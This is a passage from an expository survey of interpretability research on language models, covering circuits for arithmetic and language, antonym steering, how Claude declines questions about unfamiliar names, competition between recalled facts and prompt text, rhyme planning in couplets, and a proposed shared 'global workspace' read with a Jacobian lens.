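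Few connections were common to different tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words had a relatively high overlap, so the circuit does not depend only on how the numbers are written. The researchers also measured cross-task faithfulness, or how well the circuit for one task performs another. Every connection outside the circuit took its value from a different problem of the same kind. As before, a score of 1 matches the full model, but 0 here means that the model behaved as if it had seen the other problem. These are some of the scores for Qwen3 8B:

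| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out a sum in words | Subject-verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writing out a sum in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

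The two circuits for sums can replace each other almost completely, but neither helps to make a verb agree with its subject or to recognise that roses are flowers. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language are largely separate. The pattern held whether they kept 5% of the connections or as many as each task needed to reach a score of 0.85.

The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for naming categories scores 0.29 on sums, nearly half the score of the circuit for sums itself. It scores only 0.07 on subject-verb agreement, even though naming categories and subject-verb agreement are both language tasks. Some of the apparent gap between language and arithmetic may therefore arise because circuits transfer poorly between tasks in general.

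Kisako and colleagues also compared two tasks that require finding structure. In one, the model named the part of a sum to calculate first. In the other, it named the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. The circuit for calculating sums was also little better at finding the first step than the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" (0.36 and 0.35). The researchers suspect that models may not work through a sum step by step as people do. These results do not rule out the record of order that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues reported, because a model could use such a record in a calculation without using the same circuit to put it into words.

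Word problems combine language and arithmetic. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for sums in digits scored 0.80 on them, close to the 0.99 scored by the circuit for word problems, even though the model solved only 36.8% of the problems. But each problem and its replacement differed only in their numbers, such as whether Janet's ducks lay 16 or 10 eggs a day. Connections that carry the rest of the story have much the same values in both versions, so the method gives them little weight. It can therefore miss the connections that turn the story into a sum, even when it finds the circuit that does the calculation.

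## One circuit steering or suppressing another: opposites in three languages, and declining to answer

The two paths Claude uses for addition work in parallel to produce one answer, but one circuit can also steer or suppress another. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows steering when it gives the opposite of a word in the language of the prompt, and suppression when it declines to answer a question about someone it doesn't recognise.

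### Operation, operand and language

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, each time followed by an opening quotation mark, and it completed all three correctly. Their attribution graphs are much the same for the three prompts. Features for small size are active at the word "small", "petit" or "小". At the end of the sentence, features for opposites are active, and the small-size features lead to "say large" features. Other features respond to the language, for example to an opening quotation mark in a French text, and determine whether the model outputs "big", "grand" or "大".

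The computation therefore has three parts: an operation (taking the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. If the parts are separate, it should be possible to change one and keep the other two. The researchers tried this with each part in turn:

| Part changed | Features replaced | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" with "synonym" | Middle layers, last position | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
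| Operand | "Small" with "hot" | Early layers, at the word for "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | One language with another | First few layers, last position | "Big" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they produced French words in the French sentence and Chinese words in the Chinese one. This is good evidence that the circuit can use the same operation and operand in any of the three languages.

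The swap to synonyms took effect only when the synonym features were about 4 times as active as on their own prompt, and the researchers used 6 times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if the languages share the mechanism. Activity this strong is unnatural, so the swap shows what the later layers can respond to, but it is weaker evidence about how much they depend on these features in ordinary use.

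The three graphs also differ in detail. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. The other 17 contributed too little to the answer in at least one language to stay in its graph. The model represents much the same concepts in each language but relies on them to different degrees.

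English also works partly as a default. The "say large" features promote English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones, which depend more on features for saying the word in that language. The English quotation-mark features suppress other features that would make "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. They hardly promote "large" directly.

### How the "opposite" features redirect attention

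These graphs included an arrow from the "small" features to the "large" features, but did not show how the "opposite" features brought about the change. The "opposite" features seem to act by changing where certain attention heads attend, which attribution graphs miss because they hold attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a concrete counterexample to their own method.

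The extension that Kamath and colleagues applied to "Aunt Sally" can recover the link. It starts by writing the residual stream at the current position $q$ and at an earlier position $k$ as sums of features:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j b_j g_j + r_k.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of the features, $f_i$ and $g_j$ are their directions, and each $r$ collects a constant term and whatever the features miss. The match score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

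$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{terms containing } r_q \text{ or } r_k.$$

Suppose that a head at the end of the French sentence could attend to "petit", with these invented values:

| Feature at the end of the sentence | Feature at "petit" | Strength of the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, activity 2 | Adjective, activity 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
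| Opposite, activity 2 | Small, activity 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French, activity 1 | Adjective, activity 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| French, activity 1 | Small, activity 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Remaining terms | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If the only other candidate is "est", with a score of 1, the head gives "petit" about 95% of its attention. Setting the "opposite" feature to zero lowers the score for "petit" by 3.4, which reduces its share of the attention to about 40% if nothing else changes.

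Kamath and colleagues also worked out which heads carry each arrow. For an arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in the next layer, the part that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h \alpha_h \; a_s a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right),$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source position and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the two features. The bracket describes what the head does to the material it copies. The "opposite" features act on $\alpha_h$, which sets how much of that material gets through.

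The researchers replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream at every layer as a sum of a few features. They did this to keep each arrow to a single layer of heads. Otherwise, the number of possible chains of heads between two features would grow exponentially with the number of layers between them. But influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so a graph may describe only the prompt it came from.

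In the French sentence, a limited group of attention heads connected "small" to "large". When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. Both interventions left the concept "small" intact but disrupted the operation of finding its opposite.

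It is less clear how the heads turn "small" into "large" once they attend to the right word. They may reverse certain directions as they copy. A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, reports heads whose matrices flip some directions without changing their length. Other directions may preserve what the two opposites have in common, such as "north" and "south" both being compass directions. The post's experiments in manipulating the flipped directions directly were inconclusive.

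The pairwise sum is also limited because positions compete for the head's attention, so the toy example's score of 4 means little without the other positions' scores. Kamath and colleagues have to look for important competing positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a later method for splitting the score that also measures how much of it the identified features leave unexplained.

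### A colour that selects between two sets of heads

The same method also revealed an unexpected case of steering. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected.

Two sets of attention heads carry information from "banana" to the colour word. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the match scores of one set, called concordance heads, and lowers those of the other, called discordance heads. The pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Concordance heads turn the information they copy into features for a plausible property, which lead to "Yes", while discordance heads turn similar information into features for a mismatch, which lead to "No".

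Kamath and colleagues then replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started attending to it, and the answer changed to "No". This worked at moderate strengths, so it is better evidence than the synonym swap of what the model normally does. The same heads also behaved differently when the model judged "18+5=23" than when it judged "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that it first worked out the sum. The circuit for checking a result can therefore be separate from the circuit for producing it.

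### Declining to answer by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When a user asks which sport he plays, the model apologises and says it cannot find a record of such a sports figure. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, outside a conversation, it wrote "Pickleball". The model is capable of guessing, so something in the conversation prevents it from doing so.

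The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sport promote the names of sports. In the other, which is stronger, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features are generally active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to respond. On this prompt, they receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation, so they seem to be on by default. "Unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to become active by default when a name appears, strengthen them further.

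For Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. This suppression keeps the model from apologizing instead of answering, but it contains no information about basketball. The path that promotes sports then determines the answer.

The researchers tested this account with interventions on both prompts:

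- Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess.
- Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline.

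The last result is a problem for the account, since an unfamiliar name is supposed to make the apology more likely. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name without the requested fact

Declining by default protects against false answers only if the model usually knows the requested fact when it recognizes the name. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer.

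The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Activating them suppressed the "can't answer" features and made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough restored the "can't answer" features and made the model decline.

This fits a mechanism that responds to the name without separately checking whether the model knows the particular fact. Karpathy's name partly suppresses the default of declining to answer, and other circuits then supply a plausible paper title from what the model knows about his field. The evidence for this explanation comes from one false answer and strong interventions, so it does not show how many false answers arise this way.

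### Whether models use the familiarity signal at its normal strength

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that is more active for known entities and another that is more active for unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later examined whether these features matter at the strengths they reach on ordinary prompts.

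With the original, very strong intervention, the share of questions about unknown entities that the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature at the name to a value near the top of its natural range on another 400 questions. The share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). A value beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

They also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and exchanged the value of the feature between them. Installation puts the value for the unknown entity into the question about the known one, which should make the model decline more. Removal does the reverse. Both effects are shares of the natural difference:

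$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in how often the model declines}}{\text{difference between unknown and known entities}}.$$

In Gemma, that difference was 27.7 percentage points, so a share of 0.12 is a change of about 3 points. Besides the single features, Che and Li tested a direction computed as the average difference in activity between known and unknown entities, which can combine many features:

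| What the researchers exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Neither of the two single features had any effect clearly different from zero. In Llama, installing the direction at the name almost reproduced the natural difference, but removing it had little effect. Other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

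Another experiment varied the name used for the same entity. For example, the model answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs of questions, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name question to the other question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points, so that feature alone does not explain the improvement.

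These tests weaken the evidence for the account of Claude, because Lindsey and colleagues also relied on unusually strong interventions. They do not refute that account, which describes whole groups of features suppressing the apology in a different model. The obvious next test would be to exchange natural values in Claude, as Che and Li did.

Detecting an unknown entity may not even make a model more likely to decline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones but lowered the logits of words that begin a refusal. When the prompt asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model assigned a probability of about 99% to "Nor", the start of the country's name. The signal that the country was fake was much smaller than the activity for copying its name.

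### Corrections that come too late

Declining does not look like the default in every model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to find one. They measured the model's preference just before its first word:

$$\Delta = (\text{highest logit that begins an answer}) - (\text{highest logit that begins a refusal to guess}).$$

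If $\Delta$ is positive, the model tends to answer. In every model, $\Delta$ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. The residual stream is a sum, so the researchers could also estimate how much each attention head and MLP raised or lowered $\Delta$.

The researchers found that a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, had the most effect on whether a model answered or declined. Those that promote answering tend to come earlier. Contributions towards an answer build up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually declines. The components that promote declining act mostly after that and often fail to outweigh these contributions. When the researchers moderately amplified these late components, the share of unanswerable questions that the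 models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of questions they should have answered but declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

In Claude, familiarity suppresses a default to decline, while in these models late components correct a tendency to answer. These could be different stages of one process. Claude's graphs show which features suppress which others, while Nguyen and colleagues measured when each component affects the balance between answering and declining. They also used questions that were unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name.

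The division into components for answering and components for declining is also rough. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answer-promoting components, far more decisions changed from declining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). They conclude that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Suppressing one of two competing groups of components can therefore damage the information the model uses to choose between them.

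### Recalled facts against statements in the prompt

Two circuits can also compete when they promote different answers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One mechanism recalls "Apple" and another copies "Google" from the previous sentence. Copying won in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

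Two attention heads in the last layers accounted for most of the suppression of "Google". They attended to that word and lowered its logit, much as the negative name movers lower names in the name-completion circuit. They did not promote "Apple", as one would expect such heads to do. When the researchers removed both heads, the share of prompts on which the recalled fact won fell from 4% to below 1%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%.

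Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 met the stated condition that the model gets the fact right without the false statement. With a corrected set of prompts, they confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 and in Pythia 6.9B, the other model Ortu and colleagues used. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, similar changes to the most influential heads raised the share of recalled facts only from 15% to 22%.

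The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. When the second sentence was rephrased as a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the recalled fact in about half the cases without any intervention. Copying is presumably harder when the prompt does not repeat the sentence word for word. In many of the original prompts, the product's name also contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", and the two heads were less effective when it did not.

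The question format can be used to check whether the heads suppress one answer without promoting the other. Boosting the heads reduced copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but recalled facts rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the remaining cases, the model produced some third word, so suppressing the copied answer ("Google") evidently does not guarantee that the model will give the recalled fact ("Apple").

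Later work has made it seem less likely that individual heads have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes findings that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring memory can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), other researchers fine-tuned models to choose between the two sources and found a single direction in one layer that adjusts how much the models rely on each.

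### Telling steering from suppression

Researchers can distinguish steering from suppression by removing each one. Without the "opposite" features, which steer, Claude still processes "small", but differently, and outputs "petit" or a synonym. Removing suppression lets through a candidate that the suppressed path had already produced. The sport features were already promoting an answer about Batkin, and the model gave one once the "can't answer" features were weak enough. Complying with a request and refusing it can compete in a similar way.

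Steering and suppression also fail differently. When steering fails, the model gives a reasonable answer to a different question, such as a synonym instead of an opposite. When suppression fails, it produces the wrong kind of response, such as an apology when it could have answered correctly or an invented paper when it could not.

A single component can suppress an output and also be steered by other components. The two heads in GPT-2 suppress "Google" by an amount that depends on how much they attend to it, so anything that redirects their attention steers the suppression. The S-inhibition heads in name completion are steering heads, despite their name, because they redirect the name movers' attention.

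## A rhyming couplet: planning that coordinates many words

Most of the circuits described so far combine to produce a single word or number. A line of verse needs several words that fit together, and a language model produces each word in a separate pass. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

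The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented "rabbit" before it had written "His". They had expected it to improvise, writing the first six words without regard to the rhyme and looking for a rhyming word only at the end, when the sentence might have no place for one.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

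The attribution graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break between the two lines, which is a token with its own residual stream. The path runs as follows:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. The rhyme features activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features activate "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

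A second graph, for the word "like", contains the same "rabbit" features at the line break. These features promote a group of comparison features, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". The model is working backwards from the target word to a comparison, which is a natural way to link hunger to a rabbit.

### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It ended the line with the other candidate, "habit", and dropped the comparison, so the planned word affects the structure of the line as well as its ending.

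The researchers then tested whether the position of the intervention matters. They suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break, the only place where the planning features are naturally active.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in the same way, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure may be slightly high, since one of the "rabbit" lines they list as a success ends in "hare". After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is fluent but no longer rhymes. A poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". The later circuits evidently steer the line towards the injected word even when it doesn't rhyme or make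 much sense.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The injections test how the model uses a plan that the researchers supply, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How one stored word coordinates a line

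In the question about Dallas, the model used Texas within the same forward pass that produced the answer. The word "rabbit" has to remain available for seven passes, and the model doesn't write it until the last one. It remains available because attention heads can still read the vector at the line break. Information from that vector reaches the comparison features when the model is about to write "like", and the "say rabbit" features three words later.

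The outputs of these two circuits fit together because both circuits depend on the same stored word, so neither has to pass anything to the other. Changing that word at one position can therefore change the whole line.

The graphs do not show how attention leads from the stored word to a comparison at one point and to "rabbit" itself at another. Studies of open-weight models have since found some of the attention heads involved in rhyming and tested whether other models plan.

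### When a readable word counts as a plan

Before the work on Claude, researchers had found information about later words inside language models. *Future Lens* (2023) trained linear models to predict several upcoming tokens from a single internal vector. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a whole response, such as its length, from the model's internal activity on the prompt alone.

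*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) raises the possibility that a model's information about later words is only a by-product, since whatever helps it predict the next word may also be informative about later ones. It found little evidence that small language models prepare information specifically for later use, but some evidence that larger ones do.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions for calling an internal representation a plan for a word:

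- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word at a later position.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to choose earlier words that make room for that word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas" and use it two words later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions, because suppressing them changes the last word and the words leading up to it.

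The intervention that answers the by-product objection is therefore to change the stored value, leave the text alone, and check both the planned word and the words before it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran the first half of this test on 14 open-weight models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word clearly better from the line break than from the next position. They then took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the vectors at one position from the second run into the first. The table shows how often the model's next line rhymed with the second ending:

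| Model | Vectors copied at the last word | Vectors copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten smaller models not shown, the rate at the line break was at most 7%. The objection therefore holds for most of these models. The future rhyme can be read at the line break in several of them, but they take the sound from the last word of the first line. Only Gemma 3 27B uses what is stored at the line break.

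Ma and Rui also copied the vectors one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, copying at the last word worked in early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Copying at the line break started working at about the same depth and reached 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this transfer. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break gave a rate of 57%. Random sets of heads had no effect.

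Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts and measured the rhyme but not the words before it. They showed that Gemma plans ahead but did not test whether it stores a particular word, as Claude does, or only a sound.

### How early the rhyme affects the line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked at the intermediate words in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average vector at a given token for first lines with one rhyme, $\bar{x}_1$, and for first lines with another, $\bar{x}_2$. They then added

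$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

to that single token while the model wrote the second line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The method worked in all the models when applied at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, but the last-word result does not show that a model has computed anything about the next line at that point, because changing the vector there is close to changing the rhyming word in the prompt.

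Their other test is more informative. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what remained. Although the models no longer had a rhyme to match, every one produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line do make that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning, in which a model words a line to lead to a planned rhyme, in couplets by Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, which made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, and had the model complete each with the changed features still in place. The new rhyme was about as likely after the original wording as after the new wording.

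The two studies used different measures, and the strong changes to the rhyme features may have hidden a small effect of the wording. The results are also compatible if the rhyme affects mainly the last few words, as the circuits found in both studies suggest. Qwen3 starts the second line with little planning. Features for "near the end of a line" then direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring its sound forward. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line. Across four examples, they accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of the added vector.

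Attempts to reproduce the Claude result in smaller models have mostly failed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the model improvised the rhyme rather than planning it.

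*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a successful replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Like Lindsey and colleagues, Jacopin suppressed one rhyme and injected another at each token in turn, and found that only one position mattered. A correction from July 2026 states that this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and that the line break had no causal effect. These models therefore show the same sharp dependence on position without planning ahead. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public.

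### Plans in code, prose and stories

Planning is easier to find when it extends only one word beyond the next. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" are active before the article and promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. These results meet both conditions for planning.

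In prose, the same researchers activated features for particular words while the models continued 100 short children's stories. The larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This happened in only a few examples and depended on how strongly the researchers intervened.

Code can require a longer plan. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solves. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, removes the later one and changes at least one token between them. By this test, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The results were inconclusive for the other 36.

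One of the 13 tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When the model writes the comma after the list's name, it already represents the "1" it will need eight tokens later. Suppressing the feature for that "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

Another example suggests that the criteria are too permissive. The model was asked to find a tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the request. At "find", the model has not yet seen which number it must compute. The feature may well affect the later formula, but it cannot yet be a plan for it.

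Evidence for plans across longer texts is mostly observational. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes can sometimes detect the gist of the final answer early in a model's written reasoning, but they can't identify it precisely until near the end. Answers taken from the early signal were less accurate than those the model gave without written reasoning. Weak probe results do not rule out a plan. Probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave inconclusive results about long-range structure, even in a small model trained on an artificial grammar.

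Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured lookahead in events instead of words. They collected 2,000 stories from four open-weight models and labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The stories averaged about 12 such events. From the model's activity at the end of one event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was.

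The story so far also gives clues about what comes next, so Jung and colleagues compared these probes with predictors that saw only the text. The probes did significantly better only for the next event. The longer-range signal may therefore reflect what any reader could infer from the characters and conflicts already in the story.

They also tried to change what happened in the stories. In OLMo 3.1 32B, adding a direction associated with social events raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. The same method did not give comparable control in Gemma 4 31B, although the next event was at least as easy to predict there as in OLMo. Even in OLMo, they applied the change at every token from the end of the prompt onward, so the experiment does not test whether the model stores a plan at one point and uses it in later events.

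## A shared internal format that many circuits read and write

In the rhyming couplet, two circuits used the same stored word at different points in the line, and neither had to pass anything to the other. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) propose that this kind of sharing is common in large language models. Circuits can work together without dedicated links if they write their results in a common format that many other circuits can read.

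A shared format would greatly reduce the number of links a network needs. If each of ten circuits had to pass its result directly to each of ten others, the network would need 100 links. With a shared format it would need only 20, one for each circuit to write or read the format. The residual stream gives later layers access to whatever earlier layers have written. The stream alone does not provide a shared format, because a circuit can use a result only if it responds to the direction in which the result is written.

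The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of how the brain makes information consciously accessible. In this theory, specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small selection of their results enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. Gurnee and colleagues compare how the brain and the model function, and take no position on whether a model has experiences.

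### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and consider a tiny change to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, by way of attention, at later positions.
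2. Describe the effect with a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final vector for a small change in each number of the original one.
3. Average these matrices over all starting positions, over the positions that follow them and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text.

In symbols, the result for each layer is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

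To read a vector from that layer, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into token probabilities, as the model does after its last layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm rescales the vector and $W_U$ turns it into a score for each token. The highest-ranked tokens are the readout.

Averaging over many prompts separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the model's representation of a spider should make "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the spider direction to "8". In most other texts, there is no reason for that direction to promote "8", but it may still make the word "spider" more likely at some later point. The average therefore keeps the general link to "spider"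 and largely removes the link to "8".

The logit lens, which supplied much of the evidence about two-step questions and arithmetic, is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate results the model needed to reach its answer. The Jacobian lens found these results more reliably on all six, especially in earlier layers.

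### From word directions to the J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction $v_i$ at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could reproduce any vector at all. The definition of the J-space therefore allows only a few at a time:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space consists of every vector that such a short sum can produce. The sum that comes closest to $h$ is its J-space component, and $r$ is everything else. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream.

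To test whether the model uses a concept in the J-space, the researchers exchange it for another. They measure how strongly the directions for the two concepts are present, swap the two values and leave the rest of the vector alone. With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ for the two directions and $V^{\dagger}$ for the pseudoinverse of $V$, this is

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

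where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the value for France is 5 and the value for China is 0.5, France becomes 0.5 and China becomes 5.

### One swap, several operations

If circuits share a format, the same swap should work whatever the model does with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts for different facts about France and applied the same swap from France to China each time. The model named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the model named the yuan as the currency.

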